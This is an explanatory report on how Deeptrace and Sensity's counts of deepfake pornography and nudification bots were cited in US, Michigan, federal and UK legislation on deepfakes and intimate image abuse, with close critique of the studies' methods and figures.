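# How Deeptrace and Sensity research was used in lawmaking on deepfakes and intimate image abuse

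## What Deeptrace and Sensity measured, and how

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user, "u/deepfakes", who in November 2017 opened a forum for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum three months later, but the software had already spread. In 2018 Giorgio Patrini founded Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that builds tools for detecting deepfakes. By the end of that year it was counting the deepfake videos it could find online. It renamed itself Sensity in 2020.

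The findings lawmakers quoted come mainly from two of the company's reports. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, counted deepfake videos and described how people make and trade them. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, investigated a bot on the messaging service Telegram that produced fake nude images of women. Henry Ajder, the lead author of both, was Deeptrace's head of research and later responded to the Law Commission's consultation on intimate image abuse in England and Wales.

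Sensity sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in the problem being large and growing, and it published one of its later counts on a web page that invites readers to try its detection platform. This is a reason to check how the company got its numbers, though it doesn't make them wrong. Two outside researchers who work on synthetic media, Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, saw this at once. They told IEEE Spectrum for *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the 2019 report was a good start, but that a university should lead the next count and put it through peer review. The company has since widened its pitch, and Sensity AI's *Deepfake Threat Landscape* focuses on fraud, impersonation and influence operations.

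Intimate image abuse means taking, making or sharing sexual or nude images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or fake. Deepfake pornography means sexual deepfakes of real people. Deeptrace uses the term in its reports, though some scholars object to it. A nudification tool is software that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. "Deepfake" has no settled definition. Altuncu, Franqueira and colleagues (2021), in *DDD (Digital Data Deception) Technology Watch Newsletter*, point out that two early bills in the US Congress defined it without mentioning deep learning. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, in *Deep Fakes*, also use the word for much more than face-swapped pornography. A law on deepfakes can therefore cover much that Deeptrace did not try to count.

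A lawmaker cites a finding by quoting it in a legislative document, and relies on it by using it as a reason for a particular rule. A committee that opens its report with a Deeptrace percentage and then proposes a new crime has cited the research, but it has relied on it only if it used the percentage to help decide whom the crime protects or what conduct it covers. Lawmakers can also cite research indirectly, through other sources. In February 2026, FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking organisation, asked members of the Northern Ireland Assembly where their figures on deepfakes came from. One member's office had taken them from a campaign group's press release, which cited Sensity.

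### The 2019 count

Deeptrace's staff gathered their data in June and July 2019, using a different method for each kind of site. For mainstream pornography, they took a ranking of the ten most visited sites, typed "deepfake(s)" into each site's search box and recorded how many videos came back. One site had disabled the keyword, so they searched it by hand. They found sites devoted to deepfake pornography by searching Google for "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website", and through links on deepfake forums. For non-pornographic videos, they used YouTube, Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion. A keyword search on YouTube also returns videos *about* deepfakes, so there they counted only videos from channels that publish exclusively or mostly deepfakes, and they checked each video by eye.

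| Where the videos were | How Deeptrace found them | Videos | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most visited pornography sites | Keyword search on each site | 802 | 5.5% |
| Dedicated deepfake pornography sites | Google searches and forum links | 13,254 | 90.3% |
| YouTube channels, Vimeo, LiveLeak, Dailymotion | Known deepfake channels; keyword search elsewhere | 622 | 4.2% |
| Total | | 14,678 | 100% |

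Ajder and colleagues report a total of 14,678 videos and two figures for pornographic videos, which add up to 14,056. That is 95.8% of the total, or the famous 96% when rounded. Subtracting the pornographic videos from the total gives the other 622.

Deeptrace counted so few non-pornographic videos that missing some could noticeably change the percentage. About 940 more would have lowered the pornographic share to 90%. For that to happen, Deeptrace would have had to miss three in every five non-pornographic videos, which is a lot, but its method was more likely to miss these than pornographic ones. It used Google searches to find pornographic sites, and the appendix contains no matching search for sites devoted to other kinds of deepfake. Its list of sources does not include Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. Deeptrace left out Reddit because, it said, almost all deepfakes posted there are hosted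 on YouTube, but on YouTube it counted only dedicated channels. It would therefore have missed a face swap uploaded to an ordinary channel and linked from Reddit.

The count also missed some deepfakes. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum that the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not gone much beyond the English-speaking internet, and a search for the word "deepfake" on a pornography site misses every fake whose uploader didn't use the word. Nobody knows how these omissions, taken together, affected the pornographic share. The research still supports the finding that most of the deepfake videos a searcher could reach on the English-language open web in mid-2019 were pornographic, but the method can't establish whether the true share was 96% or 90%.

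Deeptrace also checked the pornographic rows less strictly. Its staff looked at every non-pornographic video, but for the mainstream pornography sites they appear to have used the unadjusted number of search results, and they describe no step for removing duplicates. Deeptrace also counted some videos on two of the dedicated sites that may have been shallowfakes, which are fakes made with ordinary editing tools and no AI. It excluded those two sites when it chose the five largest dedicated sites for closer study. VICE reported, citing Patrini, that the five yielded 7,144 videos. If those were all the videos on the five sites, the other 6,110 videos on dedicated sites came from the two excluded sites and a few smaller ones. Removing all 6,110 would greatly reduce the headline total, but the pornographic share would still be about 93%.

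Deeptrace did not measure whether the people in the videos had consented. In the main chart, Ajder and colleagues divide the videos only into pornographic and non-pornographic, and the appendix describes no check of consent. Yet the foreword, which Patrini (2019) also published on his own site as *Mapping the deepfake landscape*, describes the 96% as "non-consensual deepfake pornography". That is a safe assumption for film actresses and pop singers on sites of this kind, and it would be unreasonable to require proof of refusal for each video.

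Deeptrace counted videos, not images, victims or harm. The same woman could appear in many of them (the most frequently targeted appeared in 257), and a video that nobody watched counted the same as one with millions of views. Later writers have often left out that the figures cover only videos. The Washington Times (2019) applied them to "fake images and videos". In the European Science-Media Hub's *Henry Ajder* (2021), the interviewer gave 96% as the share of all deepfakes that depict some kind of image abuse. Ajder replied with the narrower claim that 96% of the videos his team had identified were explicit.

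The report's other much-quoted finding is that the targets of deepfake pornography were all women, 99% of them entertainers. This is based only on the five selected sites, which held about half of the pornographic videos. Software extracted names from the video titles, staff corrected the results by hand, and the team then looked up each person's gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, an open database of structured facts. Wikidata covers well-known people, but somebody's colleague or former girlfriend will normally have no entry there, and a man who makes a fake of her has little reason to post it on a site whose visitors come for celebrities. The method was therefore very unlikely to find many private individuals, and the 99% figure reflects what was on the public sites more than who was being targeted. The finding on gender is more reliable. Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, "We didn't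 find a single deepfake pornographic video of a man."

Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, so its 2019 count of 14,678 was an increase of 84%. Ajder and colleagues called it "almost 100%", and DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* repeated the phrase. Tech Times' *Number Of Deepfake Videos Online Rises 84 Percent* (2019) gave the more accurate figure. A bigger problem than the rounding is that the appendix describes only how the team collected the 2019 data. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the earlier count covered the same sites, and some of the increase may come from better searching.

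The press covered the report in the second week of October 2019, days after California passed its first two deepfake laws (Tech Brew, 2019).

### Gabon and Malaysia

Most public worry about deepfakes in 2019 concerned politics, and the report has a section on it. Deeptrace had given technical advice on two cases.

At the end of 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo's New Year's address. Bongo had been out of sight for months, and he looked odd in the video. Bruno Moubamba, a Gabonese politician, called it a deepfake that covered up the president's illness or death, and many people on social media agreed. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video's strange appearance as proof that something was wrong with the president. Forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation. The government said Bongo had had a severe stroke.

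The Malaysian case began in June 2019 with a sex tape that allegedly showed a government minister with a rival minister's male aide. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia. The aide said the tape was real, and police arrested him. The minister and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake made to wreck his career. International experts found no sign of manipulation in this video either, but that doesn't prove it is authentic.

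No one showed that a deepfake existed in either case. Suspicion did the damage in Gabon, and in Malaysia the mere possibility of a deepfake made the truth harder to establish. Chesney and Citron call a related danger "the liar's dividend", which USC Annenberg explains as the ability to dismiss a real video as a deepfake. The report is inconsistent on this point. Patrini's foreword presents the two cases as indications of "how deepfakes are already destabilizing political processes", whereas the conclusion, more accurately, attributes the harm to awareness of deepfakes alone. Someone who reads only the foreword could easily think that a deepfake had helped to set off a coup. The distinction matters to legislators because a ban on political deepfakes does nothing about a genuine video that people refuse to believe.

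### DeepNude and the Telegram investigation

The 2019 report also contains a case study that fell outside its own count. DeepNude was a nudification tool that went on sale on 23 June 2019 as a program for Windows and Linux. It needed one photo and about 30 seconds. It worked only on women, because its developers had trained it only on images of women. The free version put a large watermark over the result, and a $50 licence reduced this to a small mark reading "fake". After the journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the program on 27 June, so many people tried to download it that the servers failed, and the creators withdrew it, saying that the world was not ready. Three weeks later they sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Others had already repackaged the code and were passing it around. (The usage figures in the report, 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, come from the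 sellers' own listing, so some caution is in order.)

DeepNude made still images, so its output could not appear in a count of videos. The 2020 investigation addressed this gap by examining a Telegram bot that an unknown developer had launched on 11 July 2019, less than three weeks after DeepNude's launch. The bot probably ran an open-source version of the same software. A user sent it a photo of a clothed woman and got back a fake nude. Remote servers did the processing, so an ordinary phone was enough. The service was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for a batch of "premium coins" to remove the watermark and jump the queue. Seven channels linked to the bot were used for technical support, chat and sharing the results.

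Three numbers from this investigation recur in later documents, and each needs a gloss.

The best-known figure is 104,852. The body of the report gives this as the number of fake nude photos that users had posted in the two most active channels by the end of July 2020, but the summary gives it as "approximately 104,852 women". Ajder and colleagues explain that they use the number of images to estimate the number of people, and that the real number is probably much higher because nobody knows how many images users kept or shared privately. That is a fair point, but several images may show the same woman, which would make the number of women lower, and they describe no attempt to sort the images by person. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea A Telegram Network Is Sharing Fake* put the number of women whose photos had gone into the bot at more than 680,000 and attributed this to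 researchers, but the figure does not appear in Sensity's report.

Sensity also reported growth of 198% in three months, but did not include the data behind that figure in its report. The only monthly series of images in the report covers one of the two channels, where the total rose 62%, from 14,942 in April 2020 to 24,168 in July. That channel held less than a quarter of all the images, so the 198% may well describe the two channels together.

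The third figure, that 70% of targets were private individuals, comes from a poll in the bot's main channel that asked users whom they wanted to "strip"; 16% answered celebrities. It therefore measures the stated intentions of users who chose to answer, not who appeared in the images. The poll was posted on 23 July 2019, in the bot's second week, and stayed open. BuzzFeed News wrote that Sensity had conducted it, which is hard to reconcile with the date, more than a year before Sensity announced that it had uncovered the network. The report does not name the person who posted it. Sensity's researchers looked through the shared images and thought the images largely confirmed the poll. Most of the source photos seemed to come from social media or private messages, and a limited number appeared to show underage girls. The researchers gave no counts for any of this.

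Despite those reservations, the investigation found a different kind of victim than the 2019 count did. Some of the difference comes from the methods, since a Wikidata lookup finds famous people and a poll of users can find anyone. The rest comes from the technology. Making a face-swap video in 2019 took programming skill, a powerful graphics processor and many pictures of the target; one commercial service asked for 250 photos and two days. That many pictures are available of film stars but not of most people. The bot needed only one picture, and Patrini told BuzzFeed News that a Facebook profile photo would do. In the summer of 2020 he had already told Walter, for *Deepfakes* in Discover magazine, that videos were increasingly targeting YouTube, Instagram and Twitch personalities, who fall between film stars and private individuals. The pattern has continued in newer bots, which *Telegram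 deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, describes as again seeming to draw their source images from ordinary social media accounts. Some of these bots reward users whose posts prove popular.

The two kinds of victim raise different legal questions. A sharing offence, the crime of distributing an intimate image without consent, would in principle cover whoever posted the videos in the 2019 count, which were all on websites, and whoever posted the 104,852 images on Telegram. It would not cover a man who "stripped" a photo of a neighbour and kept the result on his phone. Prosecuting him would require a creation offence, a crime of making such an image even if nobody else ever sees it. Sensity's report doesn't propose one, and Patrini said only that "More legislation could help" in Tech Brew (2020). There was one early official response. Patrini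 noted in a summary of *Automating Image Abuse* that the Italian data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram after Sensity's disclosure.

### The 90–95% figure

Sensity kept counting deepfake videos but published much less about its methods. It reported 49,081 videos in June 2020 and 85,047 in December 2020, and said the number was doubling roughly every six months. By then it described an automated platform able to monitor more than 500 sources, whereas the 2019 team had worked from ten mainstream pornography sites, fewer than ten dedicated ones and four general video hosts. The 968% growth that Altuncu and colleagues calculate between the first and last counts therefore probably reflects both a real increase and a broader search.

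The claim that between 90% and 95% of online deepfake videos are non-consensual pornography dates from the same period. Later writers trace it back no further than an article by the journalist Karen Hao in MIT Technology Review on 12 February 2021, about the prospect of a legal ban. In September, *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* (Hao, 2021) repeated the range, this time as something that Sensity "estimates", and added that around 90% of the pornographic videos feature women.

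Sensity appears never to have published a method for this estimate. Its page on the December 2020 count gives no pornographic share, and Hao's September article does not explain how Sensity reached the estimate. The range may be the 2019 result with a margin around it, or a summary of several later counts. In 2019, all of the pornographic deepfakes showed women, but in the later estimate one in ten apparently showed somebody else. Without a method, there is no way to tell whether this difference came from a change in the videos or in how they were classified.

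Another 95% figure from Sensity is easy to mistake for this one. The Hindu, still using the company's old name, reported in 2020 that about 95% of the deepfake videos identified since July 2019 targeted people in film, fashion, sport and the media. That figure describes the targets' professions, not the share of videos that were pornographic.

Official bodies have nonetheless treated the range as a measurement. New Zealand's Classification Office, in *AI-powered tools and the creation of deepfakes*, combines it with the December 2020 total, reporting that 90% to 95% of roughly 85,000 videos were non-consensual pornography. That would be about 76,000 to 81,000 videos, but Sensity is not known to have published a count of them.

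## Use in US state legislatures and Congress

Virginia, Texas and California all had deepfake laws before Deeptrace released its 2019 count, so the count cannot have prompted them. The company published it on 7 October 2019, the day CNN (2019) reported the findings. California's governor had signed that state's two laws four days earlier.

| Law | What it prohibits | Consequence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
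| Virginia HB 2678 | Sharing a nude or sexual image of someone to coerce, harass or intimidate them; the bill added fake images to an existing crime | Misdemeanour | In force 1 July 2019 |
| Texas SB 751 | Making a deepfake video and having it published within 30 days of an election, to injure a candidate or influence the result | Misdemeanour; up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | In force 1 September 2019 |
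| California AB 602 | Sharing a sexually explicit deepfake of someone who did not consent, whether or not the sharer made it | The person depicted can sue | Signed 3 October 2019 |
| California AB 730 | Distributing deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of an election, without a label saying it has been manipulated | The candidate can sue or seek an injunction | Signed 3 October 2019 |

Deeptrace's earlier count, from December 2018, existed while legislators were at work, but it is unclear whether anyone in Virginia or Texas used it. *AB 730* (2019), the California Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's analysis of that bill's final version, contains no sign of the count. Marc Berman, the Assembly member who wrote both California bills, does not mention Deeptrace in his two signing announcements. Even an advance copy of the 2019 report would have come too late for the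 committee's hearing, because Ajder and colleagues include a quotation dated 23 September, ten days after the hearing.

AB 602 owed more to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored it. When Berman introduced the bill in February 2019, it would have made creating or distributing many kinds of deceptive deepfake a misdemeanour (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, 2019). By October it covered only sexual material and let victims sue instead of creating a criminal offence. The final terms deal with problems that performers have at work. Consent must be in writing and signed, and a performer can normally withdraw it within three business days. The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *California Clamps Down on Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* (2019) also includes a passage on film studios that digitally remove an actor's underwear in post-production. The law came before Deeptrace's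 finding that 99% of the women in deepfake pornography were entertainers, although the finding fits it very well.

The count was soon linked to the laws anyway. About a week after the signing, Berman's official website reposted the Tech Times article on the count, which also covered the two California bills and misprinted the total as 14,698. Doug Mirell and Josh Geller, lawyers who had worked for the union on the legal case for AB 602, cited an 84% rise found by "one cybersecurity firm" in a Daily Journal column. In December, CEB's *On the Frontier of the 2020 Election Season California Legislates Deepfakes* (2019) cited the 96% figure alongside the two laws and dated the study to July, the month Deeptrace finished collecting data. Anyone relying on that date would naturally assume that the legislature had the study when it voted.

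### SB 926 and the celebrity finding

The clearest case of a US legislative document relying on the research is in the file of California's SB 926, a 2024 bill by Senator Aisha Wahab. The bill extended the state's "revenge porn" crime, which had covered only the sharing of real images, to the sharing of fakes.

The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 926* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 23 April, contains figures from the company twice, under two names. Wahab's statement attributes to Sensity AI the finding that 90–95% of "all online deepfakes" are non-consensual intimate media. One page later, the committee's staff cite "cybersecurity company Deeptrace" for the 96% and 99% figures. Neither Wahab nor the staff mention that Sensity and Deeptrace are the same company, so a senator could easily have taken the figures for two independent studies that agreed. Both passages also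 omit that the figures cover only videos. The staff's citation gives the title of Patrini's web version of the foreword, not the full report, whose appendix explains the method.

Wahab cited the range to show that the problem was large and fell mainly on women. The staff used the celebrity finding in a constitutional argument. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court case, public officials can win damages for defamation over their official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The staff reasoned that most deepfake pornography shows women in entertainment and that most of these women are public figures, so a law punishing false depictions of them would probably have to meet the same standard. They added that people who share deepfakes of public figures are more likely to have a purpose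 other than humiliation, such as parody or political comment.

The research therefore became a reason for caution about the bill, but the staff relied on its weakest part, since Deeptrace's method could hardly find private individuals. The staff knew that private people were victims too, and described a Beverly Hills middle school that had expelled students over fake nudes of classmates, but they had a percentage only for celebrities.

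The legislature doesn't seem to have accepted the argument. The staff had also objected that the bill would punish sharing an image that no reasonable person would believe, or one that the sharer honestly thought was real. The version before the Assembly in July answered much of this objection by requiring that a reasonable person would take the image for authentic, and by covering a person who "intentionally creates and distributes" it. That version still had no actual-malice test, and it was enough that the distributor should have known that sharing would cause serious distress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024.

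### The Home Security Heroes report

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 926* (July 2024) repeats Wahab's statement with the Sensity range, but the staff's own background section cites the *2023 State of Deepfakes* instead of Deeptrace's report. Home Security Heroes, a consumer website that reviews security products, published the *2023 State of Deepfakes*. That report has a very similar title to Deeptrace's and is best known for its finding that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic.

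In that section, the committee's staff cited the report's survey of American men instead of the 98% figure. The survey found that 74% of those who used deepfake pornography did not feel guilty about it, and almost a third of respondents thought it hurt nobody if a person kept it for their own interest. The same passage appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 981* (2024), on a bill requiring social media platforms to take reports of sexual deepfakes, and in the committee's 2025 analysis of a bill on nudification tools. The survey can support a claim that viewers see deepfake pornography as normal, but it doesn't measure how much of it there is.

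The 98% figure looks like an update of Deeptrace's 96% figure, and the Home Security Heroes report does measure growth from Deeptrace's count. It reported 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, 550% more than Deeptrace's 14,678 in 2019. But it drew on more than 100 websites and 85 dedicated channels on video platforms, while Deeptrace had used fewer than 30 sites, so some of the growth must come from the wider search.

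The share has the same weakness as before. If 98% of 95,820 videos were pornographic, only about 1,900 other deepfakes existed online in 2023. That is hard to believe, but a method that looks for non-pornographic deepfakes mainly on channels devoted to them would be expected to find few. The total is also doubtful. *AB 1705* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites an October 2023 Wired article on research that found at least 244,625 videos uploaded over seven years to the 35 leading sites that hosted deepfake pornography. Some of those may have been duplicates or since deleted, but the number is two and a half times Home Security Heroes' total for deepfakes of every kind. The increase from 96% to 98% is too small, and the methods too loose, to show that the pornographic share rose.

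### Michigan's creation offence

Sensity's finding that 90–95% of deepfake videos online since 2018 were non-consensual pornography appeared in coverage of a Michigan law that reaches further than California's. Michigan Advance's *Michigan lawmakers* reported that both the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had cited the finding. A state Senate committee heard the legislation, House Bills 4047 and 4048, on 12 June 2025. Representatives Matt Bierlein and Penelope Tsernoglou sponsored the bills. The previous year's version had passed the House almost unanimously but stalled in the Senate.

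The article names no agency document and doesn't attribute the figure to anyone who spoke at the hearing. The source could plausibly be the Department of Homeland Security's *Increasing Threat of DeepFake Identities*, a general paper on synthetic media, or the NSA, FBI and CISA's *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, which is mainly about impersonation and other attacks on institutions. Nothing in the article links the figure to either, so Michigan readers had no way to check a claim that carried the authority of two federal agencies.

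The speakers quoted in Michigan Advance used cases to make their arguments. Senator Paul Wojno said someone had sent a friend of his daughter a fake image of herself and demanded money to keep it off social media. Zoey Brewer of RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, said extortionists do not necessarily know their victims and some victims kill themselves. Bierlein said families in his district had come to him.

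These cases are better evidence for the rule Michigan adopted than Sensity's percentage would have been. The Michigan Legislature's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025) imposes civil liability and criminal penalties for the non-consensual "creation or dissemination" of deepfake sexual images. It took effect on 26 August 2025, and according to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*, Michigan was the 48th state to enact a deepfake law. An extortionist can do harm with an image he has never published, which is a reason to punish making it. A count of videos on public websites doesn't show this harm, because it includes only what people have already shared.

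### Laws against nudification tools

In 2025, California's AB 621 targeted tools for making intimate deepfakes. Its sponsor, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu, had sued 16 nudification websites in August 2024. According to his complaint, such sites received more than 200 million visits in six months.

AB 602 applied only to people who disclosed a deepfake, so someone who made one and kept it was not liable. The new law still does not cover private use, but it does cover businesses that make deepfakes for private users. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* (2025), the law treats anyone who runs a "deepfake pornography service" as creating and intentionally disclosing the material. Such a service is a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to make sexually explicit deepfakes. The law presumes that the operator knew the person depicted had not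 consented, unless the operator can produce that person's express written consent.

The law also covers suppliers that help keep such a service running. If a victim or prosecutor sends a company evidence that it is doing so and the company doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is aiding the violation. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if there was malice, without showing actual harm. The Daily Journal reports that the maximum award to victims without proof of loss rose from $30,000 to $50,000, and from $150,000 to $250,000 for malicious violations.

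Sensity's Telegram investigation would have been directly relevant here, because the bot was a service of this kind and depended on a platform and on payments. Yet in their accounts of the problem, the staff of the two committees cite press reports, Chiu's complaint, the Home Security Heroes survey and an academic study of nudification apps, but not Sensity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621* (2025) also gets the history slightly wrong. It states that making deepfake pornography took "significant technological sophistication" when the state passed AB 602, and that generative AI later opened it to everyone. That was true of face-swap videos, but DeepNude and the Telegram bot, which anyone could use, both appeared before the governor signed AB 602. The company's reports would have shown that the legislature was years late in addressing this problem.

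AB 621 became law, and by March 2026 committee staff analysing another bill, AB 1705, were listing AB 621's definition of a deepfake pornography service as existing law. AB 1705 is aimed at the sites that host the material these services produce. It would require pornography sites to take reasonable care that nobody shown on them is a minor or appears without consent, and to remove a video within 48 hours of a complaint. Uploaders would have to certify age and consent under penalty of perjury. In March the bill was headed to the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

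By then the evidence had changed again. The staff open with an estimate that people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The share of deepfake videos that were pornographic in 2019 is now a weak argument by comparison.

### Election deepfakes

The 2019 count gave little support to laws on political deepfakes. Only 622 of the 14,678 videos were non-pornographic. Politicians made up 12% of the people shown on the 14 YouTube channels that Deeptrace studied more closely. If that proportion held for all 622 videos, about 75 would have shown politicians (roughly half a percent of the total). Some of those would have been satire.

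The Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *New Election Integrity Measure Signed into Law in Anticipation of 2020 Election* (2019) supports AB 730 with two videos and a warning from the director of national intelligence, who expected deepfakes in the 2020 campaign. In one video, someone had slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, to make her sound drunk. The other is the Gabon video, as reported by The Washington Post. Neither is a known deepfake. Ajder and colleagues classify the Pelosi clip as a shallowfake, but it is still fair evidence for the law as written, because AB 730 covers any deceptive manipulation of a candidate's image or voice, however it was made. The Gabon video is a poor example because it was apparently genuine.

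Most of the argument in the file is about free speech. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of Berkeley's law school, supported the bill, writing that deepfakes "add nothing to the marketplace of ideas" and that the bill used the actual-malice standard the Supreme Court already accepts for defamation. The California News Publishers Association replied that a federal appeals court had struck down an Ohio law against false campaign statements in 2016, partly because nothing guaranteed a ruling before election day, and that AB 730 had the same flaw. A coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union also objected that federal law would prevent the bill from applying to social media, where voters were most likely to see deepfakes, and that candidates could use the bill's procedures to lend weight to false claims that a real recording was fake.

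The publishers and the coalition correctly predicted how courts would react, at least to the laws that followed. In September 2024 Newsom signed three more election bills (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. AB 2839 banned materially deceptive media in campaign advertisements and other election communications (California Assembly Committee on Elections, *AB 2839*, 2024). Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655 because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

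Neither law would have survived in court even with a better count of deepfakes. Judges ask whether a restriction on political speech is narrow enough to fit the harm, and supporters of these laws had little evidence of past harm.

### Congress

The House Intelligence Committee held its hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, while Deeptrace was still collecting data, so no witness could have quoted the 96% figure. Deeptrace's report later quoted two of the witnesses. Danielle Citron, who co-wrote *Deep Fakes*, described the harm that sexual deepfakes do to women in correspondence of 16 August. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, urged governments to invest in measuring AI progress. Deeptrace also thanks both for their feedback.

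Citron therefore links the company to legislators, but the record shows that she helped it interpret its findings after she had advised Congress, not that she passed its figures to lawmakers. There is less evidence of a link through Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative who drafted an influential model law against sharing intimate images without consent. Deeptrace's 2019 report does not name her. The July 2024 analysis of SB 926 quotes a passage from Scientific American about fake images of Taylor Swift, in which Franks calls women "canaries in the coal mine" for the abuse of AI. The staff used the quotation to argue that anyone could be next, which is nearly the opposite of the finding about celebrities that their Senate colleagues had relied on in April.

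The main federal law is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act has no findings section, so its text cites no research.

Its criminal provisions cover publishing an image and threatening to publish one, but not making a fake and keeping it. Federal law therefore still lacks a creation offence like Michigan's.

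The DEFIANCE Act would add a federal right to sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, and the Senate passed a new version in January 2026. The 2024 bill opens with findings that describe what victims suffer and why labeling an image as fake does not undo the harm, but they give no figure for how many deepfakes are pornographic. Neither bill's text depends on such a figure, though sponsors may well have quoted some when arguing for the bills.

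Deepfakes also came up in the Senate two days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In written testimony, Price (2025), a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, discussed them as part of a wider argument about pornography. She cited studies in which 84% to 94% of men in the US, South Korea and Australia regularly used pornography, and a 2010 analysis that found physical violence in 88% of the most popular videos. These figures support a case against the pornography industry as a whole, which is a much broader subject than the deepfakes Deeptrace measured.

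## Use in the UK: the Law Commission review and the Online Safety Act

Before the reforms, it had been an offence in England and Wales since 2015 to disclose a private sexual photograph or film of someone without their consent and with intent to cause them distress. The offence excluded images altered to make them sexual, so it did not cover a man who posted a fake nude of a colleague on Telegram, as users of the bot Sensity investigated did. Even if it had covered fakes, prosecutors might well have failed to prove intent, because someone who posts an image for strangers to enjoy often hopes that the woman in it never finds out.

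In 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, to review the law on intimate image abuse. The terms of reference, which appear in the Commission's *Taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent*, cover the "creation and sharing" of intimate images, as well as technology that produces realistic fakes. The Commission had found a strong case for a review in a report of November 2018, eleven months before Deeptrace published its 2019 count, so the idea did not come from the company. Two law professors, Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, had already argued in 2017 that the law should include "sexualised photoshopping", and a parliamentary committee had recommended in 2018 that it cover deepfakes.

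### The consultation paper of February 2021

The Commission published its proposals on 26 February 2021. SCL's *Law Commission consults on reforms to laws around intimate image abuse* (2021) describes four proposed offences. The "base" offence was taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, whatever the motive. Two offences, both more serious, covered people who acted to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, or for sexual gratification. The fourth covered threats to share. The proposals on sharing would include altered images, such as deepfakes.

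SCL, a British technology law society, also attributes to the Commission the statement that "the vast majority of deepfakes are pornographic", but gives no source for it. The likely source is Deeptrace's 96% figure, which was the best-known number of its kind and appeared in news coverage of the consultation. The Independent reported a 96% finding that February and dated it to "last summer", which would mean 2020.

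The newspaper almost certainly meant the 2019 count, for which Deeptrace collected its data in June and July 2019. If so, the newspaper's date was wrong by a year. Sensity's count had grown nearly sixfold by December 2020, so the 96% figure described a much smaller and earlier collection of videos than a reader in February 2021 would have assumed. Sensity's Telegram investigation, then only four months old, was far more relevant to the people the Commission wanted to protect.

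The percentage of deepfakes that are pornographic also seems to have little relevance to this review. It matters to a legislator deciding whether to regulate deepfakes in general, but the Commission was deciding what counts as an intimate image. Putting a woman's face into a pornographic video harms her no less if most other deepfakes are harmless, so the case for covering altered images would have been equally strong if the true share had been 20%.

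McGlynn and Rackley (2021), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, made that case without using a count of videos. They supported the Commission's proposal on altered images (question 21 of the consultation, at paragraph 7.138) with their own research among victims and the people who work with them. Some participants said that the trauma could be as great as with a real image, and one said that "it's still a picture of you". These accounts are evidence of harm, which a count of videos can't provide, but they don't show how common the harm is.

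### Ajder's response and the final report

The consultation drew 354 written responses. The Law Commission's *Appendix 1* does not list Deeptrace or Sensity among the organisations that responded, but it does list Henry Ajder, the lead author of both of the company's main reports, among the individuals. The appendix contains only names, so it does not show whether his response influenced the recommendations. The poet Helen Mort, who had discovered fake sexual images of herself online, also responded. Hao's article of February 2021, the earliest known source of the 90–95% figure, had opened with her case.

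The final report came out on 7 July 2022. In its summary, the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse*, the Commission begins with three figures, none of them from Deeptrace or Sensity:

- Police recorded at least 28,201 reports of people disclosing private sexual images without consent between April 2015 and December 2021.
- One in 14 adults in England and Wales had experienced a threat to share intimate images, according to the charity Refuge.
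- A website that "virtually strips" photos of women received 38 million hits in the first eight months of 2021, according to HuffPost.

The Law Commission was no more careful with these numbers than US committees were with Deeptrace's. The impact assessment for its report *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022) repeats a conversion of Refuge's one in 14 adults into 4.4 million people. That would require about 62 million adults, more than the entire population of England and Wales, including children.

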